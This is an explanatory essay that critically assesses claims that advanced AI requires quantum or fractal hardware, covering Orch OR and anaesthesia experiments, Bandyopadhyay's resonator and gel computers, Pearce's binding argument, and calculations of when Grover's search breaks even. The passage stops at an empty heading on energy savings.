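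A larger experiment in mice had a different result. *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (2025) compared 12 mice that received a closely related stabiliser, epothilone D, every day for two weeks with 12 that received salt water. Half the mice lost the reflex at an isoflurane concentration of 0.75% with the drug and 0.97% without it, so the drug made them easier to anaesthetise. Paclitaxel, another stabiliser, made mice slightly harder to anaesthetise, while vinblastine, which breaks microtubules down, made them easier to anaesthetise.

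Ma and Wang nevertheless write that the mouse experiment broadly replicated the rat result. *Conscious active inference II* (2025), from the laboratory that did the rat experiment, describes the interaction between microtubule drugs and isoflurane as "dramatically confirmed". The mouse experiment supports the general claim that these drugs affect anaesthesia, but the prediction was that stabilisers would delay it, and the stabiliser epothilone D had the opposite effect. The species, drugs and doses differed, so the mouse result doesn't prove that the rat result was wrong.

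Even a reliable delay would not show that quantum states are involved. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that an anaesthetic bound to microtubules might reduce neurons' activity simply by disrupting transport inside them. Isoflurane also has other targets. *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* (2026) gives the usual account, which is that isoflurane works mainly by strengthening the brain's inhibitory signals through GABA-A receptors.

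Physicists have also tested whether gravity causes collapse at all. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) mentions that in Lajos Diósi's version of the idea, collapsing particles give off faint radiation. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported that they had searched for this radiation with a shielded germanium detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, and had found too little for the simplest version of Diósi's model. The model fits this result only if its formula treats the mass of each nucleus as spread over at least half a ten-billionth of a metre, some 20,000 times the radius in the worked example. This lowers E_G and raises the number of tubulins needed at least 20,000-fold. Penrose's own proposal doesn't include the radiation, so the experiment doesn't rule it out, but there is no positive evidence for it either.

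### A proposal to test quantum accounts of experience

Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch are among those who keep part of Penrose's idea but leave out gravity. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) propose that experience arises when a superposition forms, not when it collapses. They argue that if a collapse caused experience in several entangled qubits at once, measuring one qubit could send a signal to the others faster than light, which physics forbids.

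Their most practical test uses xenon, a gas that works as an anaesthetic although it barely reacts chemically. Its isotopes are chemically almost identical, but only some have nuclear spin, a quantum property that can store a qubit. In 2018 Li and co-workers gave four isotopes to 80 mice, 20 per isotope, and found that the two with spin were about 30% less potent. Neven and colleagues plan to repeat the comparison on fruit flies and on brain organoids, small pieces of human-like brain tissue grown in the laboratory. If the difference is real, it would suggest that nuclear spin affects anaesthesia, but it would not show that superpositions produce experience, because, as Ma and Wang point out, spin can also change the speed of some ordinary chemical reactions.

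Another test with isotopes has already produced evidence against a quantum theory of the brain. The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that entangled phosphorus nuclei, protected inside clusters of calcium phosphate, coordinate the firing of distant neurons. One prediction was that calcium with nuclear spin might affect consciousness differently from ordinary calcium. Ma and Wang describe an experiment in which both kinds reversed a deepening of anaesthesia in mice equally well.

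A more ambitious plan is to connect two qubits only through biological material, such as a microtubule or a neuron. If the qubits became entangled, the material between them must have behaved quantum mechanically. Neven and colleagues eventually want to entangle a person's brain with a quantum computer and see whether the person's experience becomes richer. This is far beyond present technology, and the result would be hard to interpret because an ordinary implant that sent new signals to the brain might also enrich experience. The researchers would need to show that entanglement made a difference when the signals were otherwise the same.

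### Pearce's argument from the unity of experience

The philosopher David Pearce argues that classical computers can never have unified minds. His argument starts from the binding problem. When you watch a red ball roll past, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and motion, yet you see a single moving red ball. Pearce reasons that classical physics can't account for this, because it describes the brain as separate cells that exchange signals, and signals alone don't merge many parts into one subject. Even if every neuron had some experience of its own, the result would only be billions of separate experiences. An entangled quantum state can't be fully described in terms of its parts. Pearce concludes that such states bind experience together, and that a digital computer has no unified experience because its design suppresses them.

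Hagan and colleagues give a similar argument against Tegmark, but Pearce's theory doesn't need the long-lived superpositions they argue for. He accepts that superpositions of neurons vanish almost at once and proposes that the mind consists of a rapid succession of them.

Entanglement would give a kind of unity, but not obviously the kind a mind has. It is common in nature, so if it were enough for a unified mind, many objects that seem unlikely to have minds would have them. Decoherence makes this problem worse because it spreads entanglement into the surroundings rather than removing it. The entangled system would then include the fluid around the neurons, and soon much else, but a person's experience doesn't extend that far. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* (2026), which is sympathetic to such theories, cautions that a similarity in formal structure doesn't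 imply a shared physical mechanism. Still, how a classical brain could have unified experience remains an open problem.

Pearce also thinks binding is useful. If so, machines without it would be limited in what they can do. People with a disorder called simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time and struggle with everyday life. But "binding" can mean either combining information, such as keeping track of which object is red and which is round, or having a single experience of the combination. Classical programs can do the first, and AI systems routinely answer questions about photographs that require it. The disorder shows that people need to combine information, but it doesn't show that they need entanglement to do so. The quantum states Pearce has in mind would also have very little time to affect what the brain does. A neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, and by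 Tegmark's estimate a superposition of firing and resting disappears 10¹⁷ times faster.

### From a quantum brain to quantum AI

This theory would show that advanced AI needs quantum hardware only if the brain maintains useful quantum states, cognition depends on them, and no classical machine can match the resulting behaviour.

Living things probably exploit some quantum effects, which researchers have reported in photosynthesis and in the magnetic sense of birds. But a short-lived effect in one kind of molecule is very different from a quantum computation, which needs many qubits to interact in a controlled way and stay coherent until it finishes. Nobody has observed this in a brain. Ma and Wang think the field has moved from speculation towards testable research programmes, but they conclude that no quantum theory of consciousness yet convincingly meets their standards of physical feasibility,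 explanatory adequacy and testability.

Even if the brain kept such states, they would still have to influence what people think and do. Tegmark argues that any hidden quantum system would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. This counts against the idea that conscious experience as a whole is a quantum state, but it doesn't rule out a quantum calculation that finishes first and then passes on its result, as a quantum computer does. Hagan and colleagues imagine something like this, with the actin gel isolating the microtubules during a calculation and then dissolving to release the result. But evidence that neurons receive such results is missing. In 2007 *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* found essentially no experimental evidence of any information processing in microtubules, quantum or classical. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has since reported microtubule vibrations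 that affect the firing of neurons, but Ma and Wang say other laboratories still need to establish whether these vibrations meet the theory's quantum requirements in a living brain.

Not every quantum theory of mind involves quantum computing. The physicist Henry Stapp replied to Tegmark in a paper with the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), that decoherence is essential to his own theory. He adds that the quantum effects it uses are not those used in quantum computation. Such a theory could be true without giving engineers a reason to build AI from qubits.

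The claim that classical machines can't match the brain's behaviour is the weakest of the three. Even if the brain were an ordinary quantum computer, the only disadvantage of classical machines would be that they need more time or memory. That would matter here only for tasks that people do well, which don't include factoring large numbers. Classical neural networks can now handle language, vision and mathematical proof, which people do well. Their success shows that these tasks don't require quantum states, though it doesn't prove that brains do them classically.

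Whether classical machines feel anything is a separate question. Neven and colleagues give the example of a toothache, which fills a person's awareness without involving much intelligence. If they or Pearce are right about experience, a classical AI system might lack a unified inner life and still outperform people at every task with a checkable result. It might never know what pain feels like, and that would be a real gap in its knowledge, but it wouldn't prevent the system from designing a painkiller.

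In its original form, Orch OR claims that the brain has an ability quantum computers lack, because the theory includes Penrose's non-computable ingredient. According to the theory, this ingredient enters when gravity collapses the quantum state, whereas builders of quantum computers try to prevent any collapse until the calculation is ready to be measured. A machine that used this ingredient would have to hold enough mass in two places at once, and shield it well enough, for gravity to cause the collapse before anything else did.

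## Frequency-fractal computing and other fractal proposals

Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group at Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, which reported the microtubule vibrations mentioned above, wants to build a computer that is neither classical nor quantum. In the proposed machine, molecules would vibrate in a fractal pattern. The group argues that advanced intelligence depends on a kind of pattern search that ordinary computers can't do but its machine could.

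### Fractals and their dimension

A fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole at many scales. The Koch curve is a simple example. To draw it, you start with a straight line and replace its middle third with the other two sides of an equilateral triangle. This leaves four segments, each a third as long as the original line. You then do the same to each segment, and so on. Every round multiplies the length by 4/3, so after ten rounds the curve is almost 18 times as long as the original line, although it takes up hardly any more room.

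If a shape consists of N copies of itself, each smaller by a factor s, its dimension is

D = log N / log s

Cutting a line into thirds gives three smaller copies of itself, so its dimension is log 3 / log 3 = 1. Cutting the sides of a square into thirds gives nine smaller squares, so its dimension is log 9 / log 3 = 2. The Koch curve consists of four copies of itself, each a third of the size, so its dimension is log 4 / log 3, or about 1.26.

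The curve is endlessly detailed but contains very little information, because the rule for drawing it takes only a few sentences to state. A laptop can repeat that rule for any number of rounds. Physical objects can be fractal only over a limited range of sizes. If the first line is a metre long, the segments are as small as an atom after 21 rounds.

### A computer made of nested resonators

Most objects vibrate strongly at certain frequencies, called resonances. If you sing a note into an open piano with the pedal down, the strings tuned to that note sound and most of the others stay quiet, so you don't have to look for the right string. *Design and Construction of a Brain-Like Computer* (Ghosh, Aswani and colleagues, 2014) proposes retrieving information in a similar way.

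Their hardware consists of "seeds". The smallest are molecules, which assemble themselves into larger seeds, which in turn form still larger ones, in up to eight layers. Each seed resonates in at least three frequency bands: one shared with the smaller seeds inside it, one shared with the larger seed around it, and one for its own processing. The shared bands link all the layers, so a vibration starting anywhere can spread through the whole machine without wires. The group calls this chain a frequency fractal because the pattern of resonances repeats from layer to layer, even if the seeds look nothing alike.

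The design uses molecular resonances instead of circuits, logic gates and programs. The machine stores an "if this, then that" rule when a molecule changes shape and some of its resonances shift. After that, one set of frequencies (the "if") triggers another (the "then"), provided the first lasts long enough. Sensors turn sights, sounds and smells into patterns of frequencies, and the hardware breaks these down into simple shapes such as triangles and circles. The machine answers questions through what the group calls a "search without searching". A question enters as a pattern of this kind, and the stored rules that match it start to vibrate. The most densely linked rules persist, and the pattern that remains is the answer.

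By 2014 the group had four versions of the machine in mind, at very different stages:

| Version | Built or measured | Asserted or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the human brain | Resonances of DNA, proteins, microtubules and neurons | One chain of twelve bands, from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ hertz (cycles per second) |
| Organic "brain jelly" | A 7-nanometre molecular seed that grew to 20 nanometres and then formed helical wires | An egg-shaped artificial brain with its own senses |
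| Software | Two pattern-recognition programs for ordinary computers | A complete artificial brain that teaches itself |
| Electronics | The "Hinductor", a coil made of capacitors | A brain of 100 billion such devices with rotating antennas |

The group measured six of the twelve bands in the brain model and derived the other six from other researchers' data. A vibration at 10⁻¹⁵ hertz takes about 32 million years per cycle, so nobody can have observed it in a brain. The group extrapolated the lowest frequencies from the slopes of shorter recordings. The energy figures are also puzzling, because Ghosh and colleagues expect computation by resonance to use almost no power, yet they budget a few hundred watts for the organic machine and a few kilowatts for the electronic one. A human brain uses about 20 watts. They say the main obstacles for one of the two programs are memory space and search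 time, which are the problems the new hardware is supposed to remove.

### Whether the size of a search can stop mattering

The case that intelligence needs such hardware rests on the clique problem. Given a set of points, some of them joined by lines, the task is to find a group of a certain size in which every point is joined to every other, like a group of people who are all friends with each other. Checking one group is easy, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of points. Ghosh and colleagues believe that any advanced intelligence has to solve this problem and that no existing computer can do so in a finite time. They write that in their machine "the size of a search space becomes irrelevant".

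There is little reason to think that intelligence requires solving this problem. People are good at recognising faces, but nobody has shown that they can find the largest group of mutual friends among a hundred strangers. The claim that computers can't solve the problem in a finite time is also wrong, because a program can check every group. The problem is hard because the computing time grows so fast as the number of people increases. Ghosh and colleagues describe even a pattern of 20 pixels as intractable, but 20 points have only about a million possible groups, which a laptop can check in about a second. They also compare their machine with a quantum search that needs only log₂ n queries for n entries. Grover's algorithm needs about √n, so searching a million entries takes about a thousand queries rather than 20.

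A rough calculation, which does not come from the group's papers, shows what happens to resonance when a search becomes large. Assume that each candidate answer has its own resonance and that one detector listens to all of them at once. Two notes that differ by one hertz take a second to drift a full cycle apart, so it takes about a second to tell them apart. In general, separating two frequencies takes about one divided by the difference between them. If n resonances share a band of width B, neighbouring ones are about B/n apart, and the time needed is

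T ≈ n/B

Suppose the task is to find a clique of 30 among 100 points. There are about 2.9 × 10²⁵ sets of 30 points. With a bandwidth of 10¹⁵ hertz, the highest frequency in the research group's brain model, telling these sets apart would take 2.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 900 years. Ordinary programs are much faster because they rule out many sets at once. If the lines between the 100 points are random, these programs usually find the largest clique within seconds.

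The machine could save time by using a separate detector for each candidate, but then it would need more material. If each candidate took up one molecule about 30,000 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom, roughly the size of the molecules in the group's later experiments, the machine for 100 points would weigh about one and a half tonnes. For groups of 60 among 200 points, it would weigh about a sixth as much as the Sun.

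The machine could instead give each point its own frequency and represent a group of points as a chord. A hundred frequencies would be enough, but the machine would still have to find which of the 2.9 × 10²⁵ chords represents a clique. Vibrating systems can settle into good solutions by themselves, and engineers have built optimisation devices that work this way. But such a system can also get stuck in a solution that isn't the best, and nothing in the 2014 design rules this out.

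Ghosh and colleagues say the machine works because "the right pattern written in it spontaneously replies back to the questioner". This describes a memory, similar to the chips in internet routers that compare an incoming address with all their stored entries at once. But to write the right pattern into the machine, someone must already have found it, and finding it is the clique problem. The 2014 paper doesn't report that the machine solved any clique problem.

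### A tape inside every cell

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols on a long tape divided into cells. Given enough time and tape, it can compute anything a modern computer can. Bandyopadhyay's group wants to replace Turing's tape with a fractal one, in which every cell contains another tape, whose cells contain more tapes, and so on without end. The group connects this to Gödel's theorem because the stored rules combine into new rules that nobody wrote into the machine.

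Putting tapes inside tapes doesn't by itself let a machine compute anything new. An ordinary computer can keep track of nested cells with a path, such as "cell 3, then cell 7, then cell 2", as a laptop does with folders inside folders. Any calculation that finishes visits only finitely many cells, so they all fit on a single ordinary tape. A program could also list the unwritten rules. By the group's estimate, the nth rule adds about n² + 1 new combinations, so the thousandth adds about a million. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to these combinations, because it is about sentences that a system can't prove, and these are consequences that nobody has written down.

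A fractal tape would be more powerful than Turing's if a machine could consult infinitely many levels in a finite time. Ghosh and colleagues suggest something close to this. The inner layers vibrate faster than the outer ones, so a signal could travel inwards, be processed and return before the outermost layer registers any change. This would make the machine faster, but only by a finite amount. A phone also performs billions of operations before its user notices a delay. The design has eight layers, and the machine would need an endless series of ever faster ones to perform infinitely many operations in a finite time.

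### The jelly and the gel

The group has also made materials that it describes as fractal computers. In *An organic jelly made fractal logic gate with an infinite truth table*, Ghosh, Fujita and Bandyopadhyay (2015) attached two dye molecules, four acidity sensors and 32 small molecular rotors to a tree-shaped molecule. They turned this into a jelly, shone light on it and recorded the light it gave off at different densities and levels of acidity. The brightest points shifted regularly along a line, on which sensors of modest resolution could distinguish 14 positions. The researchers treated density and acidity as inputs and the brightness at three of these positions as outputs. This gave them a truth table, which lists the outputs for each combination of inputs.

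The researchers measured a finite table but call it infinite because, according to their theory, a chain of oscillators has a fractal set of energy levels, so a finer detector would reveal a new table inside every part of the old one. But a chain with a finite number of simple oscillators has only as many resonances as oscillators. Heat also blurs fine detail. The researchers expect to resolve detail down to 10⁻⁵ electronvolts, but the typical energy of random motion at room temperature is about 2,500 times larger. They mention an extremely sensitive electrical meter, but detecting a weak signal is different from separating two almost identical colours. Any instrument with a continuous scale is "infinite" in this sense, without being an infinite computer. A thermometer, for example, would give endless decimal places if nothing disturbed it.

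*A general-purpose organic gel computer that learns by itself* (Sahoo et al., 2023) describes a later, more ambitious device. The researchers convert data, such as a video of a cheetah, into weak microwave signals and send them through an array of antennas into a beaker, where molecules assemble into helical wires and then into the fibres of a gel. They shine light through the gel and read the result from the hologram it produces. They report that after a single video of a cheetah, the gel could analyse videos of other four-legged animals. They also gave it genetic data on diabetes, classical songs and the problem of judging whether someone has poured water into a glass. Nine problems took about ten minutes each, and the researchers conclude that computing time doesn't depend on complexity.

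Testing nine different problems can't establish this. A better test would be to make one kind of problem steadily larger and measure both the time and the error rate. The error rate matters because an ordinary image-recognition network also takes the same time for an easy photograph as for a hard one, but makes more mistakes on the hard one. Sahoo and colleagues say the gel solves the clique problem too, but the main text of their paper doesn't give the number of points or the clique the gel found. Running the same encoding and analysis without the gel would also help, since those steps could be solving part of the problem themselves.

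In an appendix, the group argues that the gel is a universal Turing machine. If so, it can compute exactly what a laptop can, and its advantage could only be in speed, energy or materials. Such an advantage would be useful, but the argument contradicts the group's claim to have gone beyond Turing.

The reports of the jelly, the gel and the larger frequency-fractal computer come from Bandyopadhyay's group and its collaborators, and no independent reproduction of any of them is widely known. Because these claims depart so far from the rest of computer science, a replication by an unconnected laboratory would be much stronger evidence than another paper from the same group.

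### A theory of general intelligence built on prime numbers

The group has since extended these ideas to the universe as a whole. In *Revisiting Self-Operating Mathematical Universe (SOMU) as a Theory for Artificial General Intelligence*, Pramanik, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) propose that the brain and the universe run on the same code, the pattern of the prime numbers. A machine with this code would not need programming. It would pick out recurring events, represent each as a clock, arrange the clocks into three-dimensional shapes, and compare the shapes with an archive of every possible symmetry. It would then use the matches to predict what happens next.

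The theory has twelve dimensions, three each for space, time, shape and primes. Each dimension has nine patterns, which makes 108 mathematical objects. Pramanik and colleagues say that these objects can reproduce about 90% of the ways symmetries break in the universe, and that a system becomes conscious when it can imitate at least 86% of the whole. Calculating these percentages would require a list of everything that can happen in the universe and a way to count it.

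Pramanik and colleagues make some basic mathematical errors. They give 57 as an example of a prime, but it is 3 × 19. They also state that e² + φ² = π², where e is the base of natural logarithms and φ is the golden ratio, but the left side is about 10.01 and the right side about 9.87. These errors may be fixable, but they matter because the theory's central claim is that exact patterns of numbers govern nature.

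The group says it has been finding primes in signals from biological materials for over a decade, for instance in the number of peaks in a cluster. This is weak evidence, because half of the whole numbers from 2 to 13 are prime, so a cluster with a few peaks will often have a prime number of them by chance. The group would need to show that primes turn up more often than expected by chance, using a rule for counting peaks that it fixed in advance.

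SOMU is also meant to explain what present-day AI lacks. Pramanik and colleagues describe chatbots as reading out human instructions in disguise, with some randomness added. That was already a poor description of neural networks, which acquire most of their abilities from data. It is even harder to defend now that, according to Levent Alpöge, Claude supplied the decisive idea for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could have given Claude that idea as an instruction, because nobody had thought of it yet.

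### Other fractal theories of intelligence

Some proposals that connect fractals with intelligence don't call for new hardware. Wai Tsang, who promotes a "fractal brain theory", claims that a single algorithm can do the work of data compression, databases, search engines and machine learning. The announcement of his talk *The Startup at the End of the Age*, on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, calls the algorithm completely fractal because it works the same way at every scale, from a tiny controller chip to a supercomputer. The announcement promises "true AI" but gives no test results. Tsang says his code already runs on his workstation and phone, so if his claim were true, it would be evidence against the need for special machines.

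Andy Williams uses "fractal intelligence" for the idea that problem-solving ability grows in jumps. Each jump comes from a new way of connecting concepts, such as a shared language of meanings, and makes the next one possible. He worries that groups of AI systems could improve this way faster than people can supervise them. One reader of his online presentation agreed that AI systems are complex and chaotic but thought the word "fractal" added little except hype, and asked for the mathematics and testable predictions. Williams replied that insisting on mathematical proof might shut out important insights, and offered to send his algorithm privately. He may be right that some good ideas start out vague, but nobody can check this one until he says how fast ability should grow and under what conditions.

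### Fractal methods on ordinary chips

Fractals do have uses in machine learning, and none of them needs unusual hardware. Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *FractalNet*, built an image-recognition network by repeating one rule. Starting with a single layer, they repeatedly expanded the network by placing two copies of it one after the other, adding a single layer alongside as a shortcut, and averaging the two results. Each expansion doubles the longest path through the network, while the shortest remains one layer long. During training they switched off paths at random so that the short ones would also work alone. FractalNet performed about as well as the leading design for very deep networks at the time.

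Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fractal Generative Models*, applied the idea to producing images one pixel at a time. A 256-by-256 image has 65,536 pixels, and a network that relates every pixel to every other must handle about 4.3 billion pairs. A fractal model consists of generators inside generators. Suppose the outermost one divides the image into 256 squares, the next divides each of those into 16 smaller squares, and the innermost fills in the 16 pixels of each. If each generator relates only its own parts, the total falls to about 1.2 million pairs, about 3,600 times fewer. Image generation takes less computation with a fractal structure because nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones, whereas the clique problem has no such structure in general.

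In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) reports finding a fractal in the training process itself. Training adjusts a network's weights in steps, and if the steps are too large, the errors grow out of control. Sohl-Dickstein trained a small network many times with different step sizes for its two layers and mapped which combinations worked. The border between success and failure was intricate at every scale examined, across more than ten orders of magnitude. This helps explain why a tiny change in settings can ruin a training run, but it doesn't give the network any extra computing power.

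Zhao, Du and colleagues designed a fractal machine-learning computer, *Cambricon-F* (2019). Its parts are smaller computers with the same organisation and instructions, and their parts are built in the same way. A program written for a small version therefore also runs on a large one. In the designers' comparisons, two versions were on average about three and five times as fast as machines based on graphics processors. Unlike Bandyopadhyay's design, Cambricon-F uses conventional circuits and runs conventional programs.

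## The claim that advanced AI needs quantum computing power

The most practical argument for quantum hardware is that classical chips will never be fast or efficient enough for advanced AI, but quantum computers will be.

Peter Chapman made this argument in 2020, when he was chief executive of IonQ, which sells quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *IonQ CEO* quotes him telling the magazine VentureBeat that "it's likely Strong AI isn't classical, it's quantum mechanical as well". (Strong AI is another name for general intelligence in machines.) His main reason was that the brain is electrochemical. He attributed the "very limited success" of artificial neural networks to their treating the brain as electrical, and said classical computers won't be able to simulate the chemistry inside a neuron "even after a million years". He also expected quantum computers to shorten training by working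 on a problem in parallel. But he acknowledged that he hadn't looked into machine learning much. After suggesting that quantum computers could improve decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, he added, "Honestly, I don't know if that's the case or not."

Tim Dettmers, who did not sell quantum computers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington working on large language models and the graphics processors that run them. In about 2020, he wrote in comments on the forum LessWrong that general intelligence in machines was "physically impossible with classical computers". He argued that adding more chips eventually stops helping because a chip's parts can't be smaller than atoms, a given area can shed only so much heat, and signals can't travel faster than light. He expected at most a hundredfold gain from hardware and another ten- to hundredfold gain from better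 network designs, so he considered quantum computing "the only real possibility". He thought general intelligence was most likely to arrive between 2035 and 2037, and would probably never arrive if quantum computers failed.

In *Quantum Could Solve AI Energy Drain, Says Tech Founder* (2026), an AFP story published by Asharq Al-Awsat, Andrew Dzurak makes the milder claim that quantum computers could curb the energy demands of AI data centres. Dzurak founded the Australian company Diraq, which has just put a small quantum computer in a commercial data centre in Sydney and hopes to sell much larger ones.

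Chapman and Dettmers are right only if general intelligence takes far more computation than present AI systems use, classical chips can't supply it, and quantum computers speed up that particular kind of computation. Dzurak's claim requires only the speed-up, as long as it also saves energy.

### What classical chips already do

Dettmers relied on his 2015 blog post, which estimated that running the brain's algorithms takes at least 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second. He multiplied the number of neurons by the number of connections on each, by the number of branches in each neuron's input fibres, and by further factors for what had happened in the preceding moments. A 2021 reply on the same forum, *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, objects that most connections are unrelated to most branches. A simulation could deal with the connections first and the branches afterwards, so the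 two numbers should be added, not multiplied. It could also keep a running summary of the past instead of combining every recent moment with every other. These and similar changes reduce the total about 50,000-fold.

One reader of that reply noticed a more basic problem. The computation needed to simulate a brain would be enough for human-level intelligence, but a program that ignores the brain's details may need far less. To show that classical chips fall short, Dettmers needed to know the minimum required. Chapman's argument has the same gap, since an AI system doesn't have to simulate the chemistry of neurons. Nature being quantum mechanical doesn't help him either, because the atoms in a pocket calculator are quantum mechanical too.

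Even 10²¹ operations a second is now achievable, at least on paper. A modern AI chip performs around 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so a million of them could reach that rate, and AI companies own more than a million such chips.

The best evidence is what neural networks on classical chips have achieved since Chapman called their success very limited. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, lists other results on quantum games, the difficulty of a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and two long-standing questions about infinite groups and related algebras. The result that excites him most raises the proven minimum number of arithmetic steps needed to calculate the permanent, a relative of the determinant that is notoriously hard to compute.

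Dettmers could answer that his definition of general intelligence is stricter than this. He meant a system that makes none of the "silly" mistakes that a competent person would avoid. He didn't call it impossible to build a system that only had to solve problems better than people on average, and he largely agreed about this with another forecaster in the same discussion. Present systems still make odd mistakes, so they may not meet the strict definition. But these mistakes are poor evidence that the chips are too slow, because developers have already removed many like them through better training on the same kind of hardware.

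Dettmers (2025) returned to the subject that December in the post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. In FirstMark's podcast *The End of GPU Scaling?*, he argued that graphics processors won't improve meaningfully, while Dan Fu of Together AI pointed to the unused capacity of existing ones. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a family of AI coding agents that he and his colleagues at the research institute Ai2 built using graphics processors and released.

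### Which parts of training a quantum computer could speed up

In his forum comments, Dettmers admitted that nobody knew what quantum algorithms for AI would look like. He put his hopes in the growth of quantum computers, which Hartmut Neven of Google has described as doubly exponential. The number of qubits grows exponentially, and the computing resources a classical computer needs to simulate a quantum computer grow exponentially with the number of qubits. But this measures how hard quantum computers are to simulate, which doesn't show that they are good at anything else. Dettmers also thought that quantum computers would be useless for AI if the resources needed for error correction grew exponentially. In theory they grow far more slowly, provided that the hardware's error rate is below a certain threshold. Even a large, reliable quantum computer would still need a suitable algorithm to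 be useful for AI.

Training a neural network consists of a few steps, repeated many times, and the known quantum savings differ from one to another:

| Step | What classical chips do | Known quantum saving |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on examples | Multiply and add, using every weight | None for exact sums; fewer steps for estimates |
| Find how each weight contributed to the error | Work backwards through the layers once | A large one, but only over a slower classical method |
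| Adjust the weights | Write a new value for each | None, because the machine must still write every value |
| Choose settings, such as the number of layers | Train several versions and compare them | A square-root saving in the number of versions tried |

A quantum computer needs at least n/2 reads to tell whether the sum of n bits is odd or even, so it can't add up a long list exactly with far fewer reads than a classical computer. It has a larger advantage in estimating averages, where making the estimate ten times more accurate takes a hundred times as many random samples on a classical machine but only about ten times as many steps on a quantum one. But neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic, and AI chips often use numbers of 8 bits or fewer, so there is little demand for the accuracy at which the quantum method would be faster.

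Training a neural network involves calculating how much each weight contributes to the error. The standard classical method, the backward pass, does this for a billion weights with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network, and it was in common use long before 2005. That year, Stephen Jordan found a quantum algorithm that estimates a function's slope in every direction from a single query. Its advantage is enormous only over a naive classical method that nudges one input at a time, which would need about a billion runs for the same network and which nobody uses for training.

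A quantum computer might still reach a good set of weights in fewer rounds of adjustment, but nobody has shown that a quantum method generally trains neural networks in far fewer rounds. In 2020, Ankit Garg and colleagues proved that quantum algorithms cannot, in general, use fewer rounds than the ordinary method of stepping downhill for one large class of problems, functions with a single valley that may have sharp creases. The proof doesn't settle the matter for neural networks, which have more complicated landscapes. Quantum algorithms could solve some linear algebra problems exponentially faster, but only under demanding conditions.

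Chapman's reason was that quantum computers work on a problem in parallel while classical computers work serially. But graphics processors, which are classical, also work in parallel, and a quantum computer's parallelism helps only when interference can single out the wanted answer.

### Grover's search and where it breaks even

Grover's search algorithm is the most widely applicable quantum method. It only requires a way to recognise the right answer, so it can be used for almost any task that involves trying out possibilities.

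With four possibilities, the algorithm needs a single query. It starts with an amplitude of ½ on each. The query flips the sign of the right answer's amplitude. If the right answer is the third, the amplitudes become ½, ½, −½, ½, and their average is ¼. The algorithm then replaces each amplitude with its mirror image on the other side of the average. Each ½ is ¼ above the average and becomes 0, while the −½ is ¾ below it and becomes 1. A measurement then returns the right answer with certainty.

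With a million possibilities, each amplitude starts at 1/1,000. The first round raises the right answer's amplitude to about 3/1,000 and hardly changes the rest. Each of the next rounds adds roughly another 2/1,000, and after about 785 rounds the amplitude is close to 1. The algorithm must stop there because further rounds would shrink the amplitude. For N possibilities, the algorithm takes about (π/4)√N rounds.

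Each round is expensive, however. The quantum computer has to run the whole procedure for recognising an answer, and it has to do so on error-corrected qubits. Suppose this takes q seconds, while a classical processor checks one possibility in c seconds. If the classical side has p processors that share the work, and we ignore factors close to 1, the two sides take equally long when

√N × q = N × c/p

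so that √N = pq/c, and both searches then take pq²/c seconds.

If a quantum step takes 10 milliseconds and a classical check takes 10 nanoseconds, the quantum computer is faster than a single processor only when there are more than 10¹² possibilities. At that threshold, both searches take just under three hours. Against 10,000 processors, the threshold rises to 10²⁰ possibilities, where both searches take about three years. The assumed step and check times are illustrative but not far-fetched. A thousand error-corrected operations in a row, at 10 microseconds each, take 10 milliseconds, and an ordinary processor gets through about thirty clock cycles in 10 nanoseconds.

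Because q is squared in the formula, faster quantum hardware would help a great deal. Against the same 10,000 processors:

| Time for one quantum step | Possibilities at break-even | Running time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 10²⁰ | 3 years |
| 1 millisecond | 10¹⁸ | 12 days |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁶ | 3 hours |

10,000 processors is a small number for an AI company. Classical search splits up perfectly, so doubling the number of processors halves the time. Grover's quantum search gains less from being split up. If 10,000 quantum computers each search one ten-thousandth of the possibilities, they finish only a hundred times sooner than one would alone.

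More careful estimates support the same conclusion. In 2021 Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google calculated running times for several algorithms with a square-root saving, using detailed designs for error correction. They concluded that such savings won't give early fault-tolerant machines an advantage, even if operations on logical qubits become more than ten times faster. Savings that reduce N steps to the fourth root of N looked much more practical. Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer reached a similar conclusion in 2023, after comparing a hypothetical future quantum computer with a single graphics chip. Google and the companies that employed Häner and Troyer build quantum computers, so none of these employers had an obvious interest in a discouraging result.

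Grover's search compares even worse with the ordinary training of neural networks, because training doesn't try every possibility. A tiny network with 100 weights, each either 0 or 1, has about 10³⁰ possible settings. At 10 milliseconds a step, Grover's search would need almost 300,000 years to find the best one. Ordinary training handles networks with many billions of weights in months, because at every step it uses the slopes to work out which changes would reduce the error. It isn't guaranteed to find the best setting, but engineers don't need it to.

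Grover's search could still help with choosing the number of layers or similar settings, where engineers do try one version after another. But each query would be a complete training run on error-corrected qubits. Grover's search cuts the number of trials to roughly its square root, which saves few runs because developers of large models can afford only a handful of full training runs anyway.

### Whether quantum computers would save energy

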